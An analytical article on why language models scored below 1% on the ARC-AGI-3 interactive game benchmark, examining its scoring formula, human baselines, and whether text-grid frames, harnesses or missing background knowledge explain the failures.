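# Why frontier language models failed at ARC-AGI-3's interactive games

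## The games, the rules of the test and the scores at launch

ARC-AGI-3 is an AI benchmark made up of 135 small turn-based puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released it on 25 March 2026. Two earlier benchmarks in the series, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), used static puzzles: the test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids, worked out the rule that turned one grid of each pair into the other, and applied it to a new grid. By early 2026 the leading AI models did well on both. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions or a stated goal. Members of the public could solve them, but the best AI models at the time scored below 1%.

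People disagreed from the start about why the models failed. Some blamed the bare prompt and the lack of supporting software. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported Chollet's reply that ordinary humans manage the games without instructions or tools, so a generally intelligent system should too. Much of that argument depends on what a model saw, what it could do, and which people ARC Prize compared it with.

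### A game as the player meets it

The benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), calls each game an environment. Each environment has a four-character name, such as ls20. The designers also give each one a longer, descriptive name, which they keep private because it could reveal the goal.

A player who opens ls20 sees a frame, which is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The frame has no caption, and nothing in it marks which patch of colour is the player's piece. After each action, the game returns a new frame, or a short run of frames if something slides across the screen. The game doesn't change between actions, so the player loses nothing by taking time to think.

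Players have at most seven actions, apart from restarting. ARC Prize's documentation lists four keys that correspond roughly to up, down, left and right; a fifth key whose effect varies (it may rotate something, pick it up or fire it); an undo; and a click on any cell. Each environment allows only some of these, and the player can see which ones. Where clicking is allowed, the player is not told which of the 4,096 cells will respond.

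The blog post *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo* describes the preview version of ls20 as a path-finding game in which the player has to match the colour, shape and rotation of a target square and reach it before running out of energy. Players are not told these rules. A new player has to notice which patch responds to the keys, that energy is draining, that the target has a pattern to match, and that reaching it with the right pattern ends the level. The first level allows three lives to work this out.

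ls20 has seven levels, played in order. The other public environments have between six and ten, and *Schema* (2026), a paper on solving unknown environments by writing programs, gives the total for the 25 public ones as 183. The first level of each is a tutorial. The designers made it easy on purpose, to the point where luck can be enough: a player who chooses actions at random wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries. On later levels they wanted random play to succeed no more than once in 10,000.

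Later levels get harder by combining what earlier ones taught. The designers thought it was a mistake to build a game around a single trick that only gets bigger, so every environment has several mechanics. In bp35, for example, the player walks left if the cell to the left is clear, stops at solid blocks, rises when gravity points up and there is room above, and can click a green support to remove it. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) describe these four mechanics in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, where they catalogued 354 mechanics from the source code of all 25 public environments. A player needs 320 of them to finish every game, or about 13 per game. Each mechanic is simple, and the difficulty is in finding them all and using them together.

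### What the designers set out to test

Chollet has long argued that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills, and that a test of skills it already has misses the point. The *ARC-AGI-3* report breaks this down into four abilities:

- Exploration: getting information by acting, since the game volunteers very little.
- Modelling: turning what one has seen into a world model, a working account of the game that predicts what an action will do.
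- Goal-setting: deciding what to aim for when nobody has said what counts as winning.
- Planning and execution: finding a sequence of actions that leads to the goal, and changing course when the result is a surprise.

A single score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), covers all four. It compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with a human baseline. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can reason at any length between actions without lowering its score, but aimless actions count against it.

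The designers also limited what a player needs to know in advance to core knowledge priors, a term they take from the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler. These are basic notions that people are supposed to share regardless of schooling. The games use four: objects persist, move, collide and hide one another; shapes have symmetries, rotations, insides and outsides; things fall, keep moving and bounce; and some things act with intent and pursue goals. The games exclude numbers, letters, pictures of real objects such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go".

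The games were also supposed to differ from existing video games and from one another. The designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the combined length of two separate solutions.

The 135 environments fall into three sets. The public set has 25, which anyone can play and study. The semi-private set has 55, which ARC Prize keeps hidden and uses to test commercial models. It is only semi-private because the frames pass through the companies' servers during testing. The private set has the other 55, which are for a prize competition, and almost nobody outside ARC Prize has access to them. The scores ARC Prize reports for commercial models come from the semi-private set unless it says otherwise.

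Sources conflict on which set of games is harder. The April 2026 version of the report calls the public set "materially easier" than the private ones, which it says were designed to cover more mechanics, and less familiar ones. ARC Prize's current testing policy says, without explaining the reversal, that the public set is harder than the semi-private one and that systems should be expected to score higher on the hidden games. A score on one set is therefore a poor guide to a score on another, and the set needs to be named each time.

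### What the models received

All four systems that ARC Prize tested at launch were large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and that answer requests by producing text piece by piece. A reasoning model is a language model further trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The context window is the limit on how much material a model can take into account at once. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so a long game soon approaches that limit. A harness is the software that passes the frames to a model, keeps its history and sends its moves to the game.

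ARC Prize kept its own harness as plain as it could, because a clever harness contains a good deal of its author's intelligence and the foundation wanted to measure the model's. It used this harness, which it later named the Standard harness, for every company's models. The models could not run code, search the web or use any other tools, except any that a company might run unseen behind its own interface. ARC Prize set up a separate community leaderboard for people who wanted to build their own harnesses.

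The instructions were short and began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest told the model to reply with the exact action it wanted, explained that the last action in the reply would be carried out, and ended, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." The instructions didn't mention rules, levels or what counted as winning. To save money, ARC Prize stopped a model on any level once it had taken five times as many actions as the human baseline.

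The last sentence of the prompt hinted that a model could use its reply to keep notes, since whatever it wrote there would still be available on its next move. In June 2026, ARC Prize reported in a thread titled *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* ("SOTA" is short for state of the art) that GPT and Gemini models had tended to reply with only the action, such as "ACTION1". The foundation reworded the prompt to say explicitly that context would carry forward, but it did not retest the six models it had already scored, because doing so would have cost about $40,000. The launch scores of OpenAI's and Google's models therefore probably come from games in which the models left themselves no notes.

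### The people who played

ARC Prize collected its human data in person at a testing centre in San Francisco, from members of the public not selected for skill at puzzles. Sessions lasted 90 minutes. Participants earned a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each environment they solved. They had one attempt at each environment, were prompted to wrap up after 20 minutes and had to stop at 30. They could restart the level they were on but could not go back to earlier ones.

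According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, released with the data for the public games on 14 April 2026, the human participants had the same information as the models: the prompt and a list of the available actions. Nobody told them the test had anything to do with AI. Visitors to the preview games on the web got slightly more information. On the page for one of those games, ft09, ARC Prize told players they would have to discover the controls, rules and goal by playing, which the prompt doesn't explicitly state.

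The *ARC-AGI-3* report counts 486 participants, 414 candidate environments and 2,893 attempts. The data release has 458 participants. The report mentions leaving out the sessions of people who clicked through games without trying, which might account for the difference, but neither document explains it. Ten people were meant to try each environment. An environment qualified for the benchmark only if at least two people each solved every level, independently and on first sight. Environments that fell short went back to their developers.

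ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that "Humans score 100%". This means that for every environment, at least two people out of roughly ten completed all of it the first time they saw it. The result was certain in advance, because ARC Prize included only environments that met this standard.

A typical participant did not solve every game. ARC Prize's counts for the 25 public games add up to 342 plays, and 145 of those, or 42%, ended with the game solved. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, and six of 13 finished ls20. Two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80, so both games only just qualified. In ka59, three of the ten players did not finish even the tutorial level.

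A player scores 100% by matching the human baseline on every level. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so people who got stuck there don't affect it. The LessWrong user momom2 called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for the models "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen the measure to produce that result, since human performance defines 100%.

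This complaint about the slogan seems right. A fair summary would be that each game was within reach of some ordinary adults, and that the average visitor to the testing centre finished somewhat less than half of the public ones. The complaint is a much weaker argument against the gap itself. People who failed to finish had often got a long way. On bp35, which had two full solutions in 14 plays, ten people cleared at least six of the nine levels. Many who failed also seem to have given up rather than run out of time. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, and because each solved game earned $5, it made sense to drop a hard one and try the next.

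Liu and colleagues later recruited paid players online, gave them up to an hour per game and asked them to think aloud. They kept only successful playthroughs, 144 in total from 64 people, covering all 25 public games. The data therefore cannot show a completion rate, but they confirm that people outside ARC Prize's own sessions could finish each of these games.

### The launch scores

Different sources give different launch scores for the same four models. The launch announcement gave a single figure of 0.26% for "frontier AI". The Decoder, using that week's version of the technical report, listed four scores, the highest of which was 0.37%. The version dated 20 April lists four different scores, still labelled as scores at release, the highest of which is 0.50%.

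| Model | Report at launch, original scoring | Report of 20 April, revised scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT 5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok-4.20 (xAI) | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Most of the difference between the columns comes from a change to the scoring on 14 April, recorded in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). Until then, the human baseline for a level was the second-best player's action count. It then became the middle-ranked player's, which is easier to match. ARC Prize also raised the most that a player could earn on a single level from 100% to 115%. One reason was that in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the best action count out of reach, however well the person played afterwards. Neither change can lower a score, and three of the four models' scores rose.

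GPT 5.4's score fell from its original 0.26%. The new scoring cannot explain the drop if the model played the same games, and neither can rounding, since 0.26% would round to 0.3%. ARC Prize released new versions of 15 public environments on the day it changed the scoring. One guess is that it also revised some of the hidden environments and ran the models again, which could have moved a score in either direction. The 0.26% in the launch announcement matches GPT 5.4's original score, not Gemini's higher one, which may have arrived too late to be included.

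From here on, "launch score" means the figure in the April column. Later models were scored under the same revised rule, so their scores can be compared with the April figures but not with the original ones.

The order of the four models means very little, because Gemini led in one column and Opus in the other, and ARC Prize's testing policy is to score a single run per model rather than average several. More notably, all the scores are very low. On 55 games, a score of 0.50% is equivalent to earning about a quarter of the credit for solving one game at the human baseline and no credit for the other 54.

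Scores stayed below 1% into May 2026, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 on the semi-private set. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had largely solved the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private set with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves.

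## How the scoring formula turns partial play into scores near zero

RHAE depends on how many levels a player finishes, which levels they are and how many actions each one took, so Claude Opus 4.6's launch score of 0.50% does not mean that it finished one level in 200. A player can get fairly far into a game and still earn very little credit. The launch scores could therefore have come from models that could hardly play, or from models that played slowly and got stuck after a level or two. The formula isn't enough to fully determine which happened, but it does limit how much progress the models could have made with scores this low.

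### From actions to a score

Each completed level has a human baseline, *h*, and the number of actions the player took, *a*. The level score is the ratio of the two, squared:

$$S_\ell = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2\right)$$

A player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, however close the player came to finishing it.

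The 1.15 is the most a player can earn by beating the baseline. The text of the *ARC-AGI-3* report puts the maximum at 115%, but its printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%. The text is right. ARC Prize's current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, also gives 1.15 as the maximum. *OPINE-World* (2026), a paper about a system that plays the games by writing programs to model them, reproduced 1,296 level scores from public scorecards with the cap applied after squaring. Two more papers on game-playing systems, *VISTA* (2026) and *Workspace Optimization* (2026), also apply the cap after squaring. The misprint makes almost no difference to the launch scores, because it matters only for players who beat the human baseline by a clear margin.

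A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, and the weight of each level is its number. In a five-level game the weights add up to 15, so the first level counts for a fifteenth of the score and the last for a third. ARC Prize's reason is that players can sometimes get through a tutorial level by luck, while later levels require them to understand the game. There is one further limit. If a game has *n* levels and the player completes the first *k*, the game score cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight:

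$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell},\ \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\ell\,S_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell}\right)$$

A player who completes four levels out of five can therefore score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, even by finishing those four in fewer actions than any human. In a completed game, though, a fast level can make up for a slow one. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and a player takes 9 actions on each of the first four levels and 12 on the fifth. The player scores 99.8%, compared with 89.8% under the original rules, which capped each level at 100%.

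The benchmark score is the average of the game scores, so a game with ten levels counts the same as a game with six. ARC Prize scores levels separately because their lengths differ so much. In vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five. If only the total number of actions in a game counted, using 10% more actions on level 6 would lower the score as much as doubling the actions on level 1.

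### A worked example

These are the scores for a five-level game with a baseline of 10 actions on every level.

| What the player completes | Actions per level | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 50 | 0.27% |
| Level 1 only | 30 | 0.74% |
| Level 1 only | 10 | 6.7% |
| Levels 1 to 3 | 10 | 40% |
| Levels 1 to 4 | 10 | 66.7% |
| All five levels | 50 | 4% |
| All five levels | 20 | 25% |
| All five levels | 10 | 100% |

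In the table, a player who solves the whole game at a fifth of human efficiency scores 4%, less than a player who efficiently clears only the tutorial. This looks odd because most people would say that only the first player had learned the game.

The first level, a tutorial, counts for less in the real games than in this example, because they all have at least six levels. It is worth 4.8% of a six-level game, 3.6% of a seven-level game and 1.8% of a ten-level game. Across the 25 public games, a model that finished only the first level of each, in the human number of actions, would score 3.5%. With twice as many actions it would score 0.9%, and with three times as many, 0.4%, so a model can clear the first level of every game and still score below 1%.

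### The cutoff at five times the human count

On a level with a baseline of 10 actions, a model that hadn't finished after 50 actions was stopped and couldn't continue the game. The *ARC-AGI-3* report calls the cutoff's effect on scores negligible, since finishing the level any later would have earned less than 4%.

That is true of the level where the model stops. But players take the levels in order, so a model that runs out of actions on level 1 can't play any later level. In the example game, a model that needed 60 actions to work out the rules on level 1 and then played the other four levels at human pace would score 93.5% without the cutoff and zero with it.

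The action limit is tight on short tutorials. The first level of vc33 needs fewer than five actions, so a model had fewer than 25 to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The human testers had a time limit instead.

The cutoff doesn't seem to have hidden any spring 2026 models that were slow to start but would then have played well. In its analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, ARC Prize listed as a common failure that a model would beat a level and then fail to build on what had worked. More actions on level 1 would probably have helped such models a little, mostly by letting them reach a second level and get stuck there. Later evidence does make a slow start followed by good play plausible in general. After testing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize described a "binary-like pattern" in frontier models, in which a model usually plays about as efficiently as people do once it understands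 a game's mechanics.

### How much play a score below 1% allows

Because the cutoff limited models to five times the baseline number of actions on each level, every level a model completed earned at least 4%. Without the squaring, a model's score could therefore be at most five times higher. If every completed level earned full credit regardless of the number of actions, the score could be at most 25 times higher.

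| Model | Launch score | Ceiling without squaring | Ceiling with full credit for completed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.20% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.10% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

A model would reach these extremes only if it had finished each of its completed levels at the last moment before the cutoff.

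The last column still includes the weights, which favour later levels. In a seven-level game, the first two levels together carry 10.7% of the weight. The most favourable reading of Opus 4.6's score is that it typically completed two levels per game, using nearly five times as many actions as the human baseline on each. The least favourable is that it completed about eight of the 55 tutorials at human pace and nothing else. Both readings assume that the hidden games have about as many levels as the public ones. Grok's score is too low for it to have finished every tutorial, even at the slowest pace the cutoff allowed.

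Raw counts of completed levels would narrow this down, but ARC Prize publishes only overall scores for the hidden games. For the 25 public games, a catalogue entry from Stanford's AIMS Lab, also titled *ARC-AGI-3*, records how far five models got in the released runs. Between them, the models reached 117 of the 183 levels. Every run begins on level 1, so they reached 25 of those levels without completing any, and each of the other 92 by completing the level before it. This count pools the best progress of all five models under many settings, so it cannot show how many levels any one launch model completed.

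The *ARC-AGI-3* report gives Opus 4.6, playing without a specialised harness, a score of 0.0% on both bp35 and a variant of tr87. Completing the first level, which is a tutorial, as slowly as the cutoff allowed would normally have produced a reported score of 0.1% or 0.2%, so the model very probably failed that level in both games.

People did much better on tutorials. In the five public games for which ARC Prize lists every player's result, 43 of 50 players finished at least the first level.

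The launch models most likely finished some tutorials, failed many others and rarely got much further. The arithmetic alone cannot prove that they failed tutorials, except in Grok's case, but it does rule out that they were solving the games and losing their credit to a harsh formula. The formula made a bad result look worse, with the squaring lowering scores by a factor of five at most, but the models had little success to begin with.

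### The objection to squaring

momom2 complained that the formula "punishes sub-human performance quadratically for no reason". ARC Prize does give a reason. With an unsquared ratio, a player who took twice as many actions as the baseline would still get half the credit, and the designers thought this too generous to separate nearly human play from much worse play.

Chollet's broader defence is that the score should discourage brute force and reward players for the harder levels. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, the top two entries in ARC Prize's summer 2025 competition on preview games both tried as many actions as they could, hoping to hit a winning combination by chance. The better one scored 12.58%. A measure that counted only finished levels would have favoured this kind of search, given enough actions.

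The designers also cite a precedent from robotics, Success weighted by Path Length (SPL), which Peter Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2018 for robots that navigate to a target. A robot that reaches the target scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route it took, and a robot that fails scores zero. SPL is a good precedent for counting wasted steps but not for squaring, because it leaves its ratio unsquared. It is stricter than RHAE in one way, because it compares the robot's route with the best possible one, while RHAE compares a model's play with that of a person who was also new to the game.

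OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that models are not told how the benchmark scores them. They were prompted to win, and without information that actions were being counted, they had no particular reason to use fewer actions. The human testers had no financial reason to do so either, since their bonus for solving a game did not depend on speed, although some restarted levels to solve them more efficiently.

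The more serious problem with squaring, which momom2 also raised, is that it makes low scores hard to interpret. The measure is most informative close to human performance. Near zero, a model that finishes every tutorial quickly scores 25 times as much as one that finishes the same tutorials just inside the cutoff. Opus may have scored 0.50% to GPT 5.4's 0.20% because it finished more levels, or only because it wasted fewer actions on the same ones.

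### Which people the models had to match

The human baseline comes from first attempts only. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that the aim was to measure learning rather than memory. ARC Prize left early web players' data out of the official baseline because some of them might have played anonymously before logging in.

When an even number of people completed a level, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two as the baseline. If four people finished a level in 8, 10, 14 and 20 actions, the baseline is 14. Under the second-best rule in force until 14 April 2026, it would have been 10. A model that took 28 actions would score 12.8% under the old rule and 25% under the new one. A shift of this size across all levels would be enough to explain why Opus 4.6's score doubled from 0.25% to 0.50%.

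The new rule makes no difference on the hardest levels, because when only two or three people finish a level, the second-best player is also the middle-ranked player. This happened on the final levels of bp35, g50t, ka59, sp80 and su15.

The new versions of 15 public games, released the same day, also make scores harder to compare. *Workspace Optimization* found that the human baselines for those games rose from a total of 9,215 actions to 10,253. The baseline for sc25 rose by 62%, while the one for su15 fell by 36%. Switching from the second-best player to the middle-ranked one cannot lower a baseline, so su15 itself must have changed. Scores from before and after 14 April may therefore differ because of the formula, the games or the model.

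Critics reasonably objected that the original rule compared models with unusually good players, since it used the second best of about ten people. The revised rule uses the middle-ranked player, which is fairer, but it still leaves out everyone who failed the level. The baseline for a whole game may also combine results from different people, because the middle-ranked player can change from level to level.

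The Decoder warned at launch that humans and machines were not being measured on the same scale, and the 100% in ARC Prize's slogan is not an RHAE score. Comparing people with models requires scoring the human playthroughs with the same formula, including the failures. OpenAI did this in July 2026 with the official gameplay logs and estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. Earlier, momom2 had estimated from the report's graphs that the human average was between 40% and 80%.

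OpenAI's 48% figure for humans is consistent with what ARC Prize published, although OpenAI was defending its own model's results at the time and had an interest in a low human figure. Players solved the game in only 42% of plays. In the five games with complete results, unfinished levels would limit the average human score to about 67%, before any deduction for slow play.

Using the human average of 48% instead of 100% roughly halves the gap between people and the launch models, but the gap is still very large. The comparison is rough because the 48% is for the public games and the launch scores are for the semi-private ones. The choice of games can make a large difference. In June 2026, ARC Prize reported that Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public set and 1.4% on the semi-private set. Even if the launch models' scores had risen by the same ratio, none would have reached 2% on the public games.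 The 48% is more useful for judging later models tested on the same games. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 13.3% on the public set with the Standard harness in July 2026, a little over a quarter of the human average.

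## Whether the models could read the game frames

People at the testing centre saw each frame as a coloured picture, while the Standard harness sent it to the models as text, in a grid of 4,096 numbers. Some critics blame this difference for the low scores, suggesting that the models may have been able to reason about the games well enough but couldn't read the frames. ARC Prize rejected this explanation in the *ARC-AGI-3* report, but the test it relied on doesn't settle the question.

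### A frame as text

The harness writes a frame row by row, with a number for the colour of each cell. A small plus sign in colour 3, on a background of colour 0, would look like this:

```
0 0 0 0 0
0 0 3 0 0
0 3 3 3 0
0 0 3 0 0
0 0 0 0 0
```

Laid out as a square, the plus is easy to spot. But a language model takes in text as one long sequence, so what it receives is closer to this:

```
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 3 0 0 0 3 3 3 0 0 0 3 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
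```

The cells of the horizontal bar are still next to each other in the sequence, but the cells of the vertical bar are now separated. Cells that touch vertically are five places apart here and 64 places apart in a real frame. The text contains all the information in the picture, but the model has to use positions in the sequence to work out which cells touch.

Movement is awkward in the same way. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) shows a turn of ls20 in which the player's piece, a five-by-five block of cells, moves up five cells. In the text, each of the block's numbers shifts 320 places. If the block had moved the same distance sideways, each would have shifted only five.

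Frames are also long. OpenAI's models use about one token (the unit in which a language model processes text) for each cell, so a frame takes about 4,000 tokens. An action that sets off an animation can return up to seven frames.

The models had already done well on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, which were also presented as text grids. But those grids had at most 30 by 30 cells, less than a quarter as many as a game frame. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2026) argues that even these puzzles are an inherently visual task that researchers had been treating as a language task.

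### The claim that the models could not see

Banwait, an independent researcher, argues that how well a model plays depends on its spatial perception, not its planning. In October 2026, Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the launch models, the first level of ls20 in four forms. The human baseline for the level is about 10 actions.

| What the model received | Actions used |
|---|---|
| Frame as numbers | 200–300, without finishing |
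| Frame as a picture | 12–24 |
| Picture with a description of its parts | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to run Python | 6 |

The difference between numbers and pictures is large, but the evidence for it is weak because Banwait ran only one trial of each form, on one tutorial level. It's also unclear why a single trial should yield a range.

Banwait also tried a harder level of ls20. The model used up all its actions when it had only screenshots, but finished in six actions when it also had a written briefing. Banwait concludes that the model could plan all along and had only misperceived the game. But the briefing explained what the objects were, how they worked and how they depended on one another, which is most of what a player of ls20 is supposed to discover. That information would also help a person who could see the game clearly, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had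 failed because it misperceived the game.

Much of the disagreement comes from a broad use of the word "perception". Banwait coins "perceptual misinduction" for a wrong belief about what an object is or does, and blames it for 72% of the points that Banwait's own game-playing system lost in one run. This definition counts nearly any failure to learn the rules as a failure of perception. But a player of the game bp35 can see a green block clearly and still not know that clicking it removes it.

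Banwait's other results make the narrower claim look weaker. The system, Sarbloh, includes software that finds the objects in a frame, calculates which places the player can reach and spots matching shapes. It passes these facts to the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as a short briefing and a map. On the public set, Sarbloh scored 59.4% without the briefing and map and 63.5% with them, in one run each. That four-point gain is small for a supposedly deciding factor. However, the model could run Python in both runs, so it never had to rely on reading raw numbers.

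The software recovered every cell correctly in all 23 games that Banwait had held back for testing, but it identified the player's piece in only six of the 14 that use the keyboard. A single frame usually doesn't show which piece the player controls, so the player has to press a key and see what moves.

### The Duke test

ARC Prize intended the games' difficulty to come from reasoning, not perception. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, neither reading the frames nor the text format limited the models. Its evidence is a harness that Alexis Fox, Junlin Wang and two colleagues at Duke University built before the launch.

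ARC Prize had hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games: ls20, ft09 and vc33. The Duke harness let a model write and run Python code to retrieve information from its history of frames and actions. It solved all three games in about as many actions as people needed. ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not had access to. On a variant of tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On bp35, it scored 0.0% with and without it.

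ARC Prize reasoned that the frames could not have been the obstacle because Opus 4.6 could play tr87 almost perfectly through the existing interface. The Decoder repeated this conclusion in its launch coverage.

This argument has a gap, because a model with Python does not have to read the frame. It can write a short program that lists the position, size and shape of each connected patch of colour, and then reason about the list. The tr87 result shows that the text contained what Opus 4.6 needed and that the model could extract it with code, but not that it could have done so by reading. Without the harness, the model scored zero.

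The Duke team evidently regarded reading frames as a weak point. In July 2026, the same four researchers published a successor to their harness, *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its prompt instructs the model to parse the record of past frames with code, since reading whole frames "can introduce precision errors". The prompt also suggests looking for connected patches of colour, much as Banwait's software does. Other builders made a similar choice. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a winning competition entry, The Duck, that turns the game state into Python variables.

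*PRO-LONG* also has some of the best evidence that a model could read text frames without code. Fox and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the public set with up to 500 actions per game, showing it each frame as text with one character per cell. They varied the tools it could use on a complete log of the game:

| Tools | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading only | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |

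The 23.1% score is not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 0.43% on the semi-private set with the Standard harness, because the games, the prompt and the memory available to the model all differed. But a model could hardly have scored 23.1% by reading text frames if it could not make sense of them. Access to Python added another 11 points, but only part of that gain can be due to better perception, because code also helps a model plan.

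The failure on bp35 is harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 had the same Python tools there as on tr87, so being able to parse frames with code was not enough. But the game is visually crowded, and a program that lists patches of colour leaves the model to decide which belong together. bp35 was also one of the hardest public games for people. ARC Prize gives one score per game and condition, and Fox and colleagues found that scores varied widely between runs of the same model.

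The Decoder's account also oversimplifies the contrast by describing 97.1% as the score on a "known environment" and 0% as the score on an unfamiliar one. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games for which the researchers built their harnesses, so the harness seems to have carried over to a new game in the case of tr87.

Replays are better evidence than the Duke test for ARC Prize's position, because they show what models could recognise without code to help them. ARC Prize's replay analysis found that by its fourth step in cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified that one of the keys rotated a container. In ar25, it recognised mirrored movement just as quickly. To recognise a rotation or a reflection in text, a model has to compare shapes spread over many rows. Opus 4.7 could do this at least some of the time, but it still scored 0% on cd82.

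### Pictures compared with text

*VISTA*, an October 2026 paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), includes the largest comparison of pictures and text. It describes a harness that shows models each frame as an image. The researchers first replaced the text frames in ARC Prize's own harness with pictures. With pictures, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% on the public set, compared with the 13.3% that OpenAI had reported for text in July.

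The two runs differed in more than the format, so this result supports the critics less strongly than it first appears to. The 13.3% run used OpenAI's programming interface, while the MIT researchers ran the model through Codex, OpenAI's coding product. They therefore treat the 13.3% as an outside reference rather than a control. OpenAI had already raised the same model's score to 38.3% with text frames by preserving its reasoning and condensing its history, so differences in how the software handles memory can change the score a lot.

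A frame also takes up less memory as a picture, about 308 tokens compared with roughly 4,000 as text. A history of 175,000 tokens can hold about 40 text frames or 570 pictures. The MIT researchers suggest that this saving contributed to the higher score because it left the model more room to reason. Part of the gain may therefore have come from the model remembering more of the game rather than seeing it better.

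A later experiment in the same paper is a fairer test. The researchers switched the frames from pictures to text in their finished harness, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 99.0% with pictures, and changed nothing else. The score stayed about the same, though the model took slightly more actions and used 71.9 million tokens per game instead of 30.7 million. With good enough memory and tools for re-examining old frames, GPT-5.6 Sol could play almost as well from text as from pictures.

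Pictures also have weaknesses. The MIT researchers raised the score from 94.1% to 99.0% by letting the model look up the exact colour values of chosen pixels, which suggests that it sometimes misjudged fine detail. Shrinking the pictures to 128 pixels a side lowered the score. Redrawing the games in 3D reduced the score to 84.1%, and the model needed 20,640 actions instead of 9,126. The rules had not changed, so this is fairly direct evidence that a game's appearance can affect how well a model plays.

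A model given a picture does not necessarily see what a person sees. The MIT researchers also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 39 visual puzzles from BabyVision that required tracing a path through a maze or following a line. It got 41.0% right from a single look at the picture and 63.2% when it could zoom in. People get about 92%. Some builders use both text and pictures. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), for example, describes a harness that supplies every frame in both formats, but the paper does not compare the two.

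Later models also did much better with text alone. Claude Opus 5.0 scored 40.7% on the public set with ARC Prize's text frames and no code. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private set with the Standard harness, which also uses text frames. The text format therefore did not rule out high scores, although later models may have been better at reading it.

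A direct test of the critics' claim would give all four launch models both kinds of frame, with the same memory and action limits. Banwait's trial with Gemini 3.1 Pro comes closest, but it covers only one level of one game. Text frames probably made the launch models somewhat less accurate and used a lot of their memory. They are unlikely to be the main reason for scores below 1%, since Opus 4.7 could recognise rotations and reflections in the same kind of text and still fail to work out what they were for.

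## Playing without stored knowledge or language

A model that can read a frame still has to work out what the shapes in it are for. Language models can usually draw on a lot of stored knowledge for this, because their training text includes manuals, walkthroughs and discussions of almost everything people do. In March 2026, The Decoder argued that no leading model passed 1% at launch because the benchmark "strips away their biggest advantages", including this kind of knowledge.

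The article doesn't list those advantages and mostly stresses that the models had no instructions, hints or custom harness. The outlet's coverage of the 2025 preview, *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*, did specify that the games leave out language, trivia and cultural symbols. In May 2026, ARC Prize similarly described the finished games as lacking "the cultural knowledge a model would usually lean on". With these details added, the argument is that language models do well on things people have written about, and nobody had written about these games.

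### What the designers left out

Most commercial games use pictures to show players how the game works. A heart means health, a key opens a door, and spikes are dangerous. The ARC-AGI-3 games have no such pictures, and no words, numbers or colour conventions.

Losing these clues makes a game harder for people too. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a small platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door, then redrew it in several ways while keeping the same underlying structure. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

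| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes |
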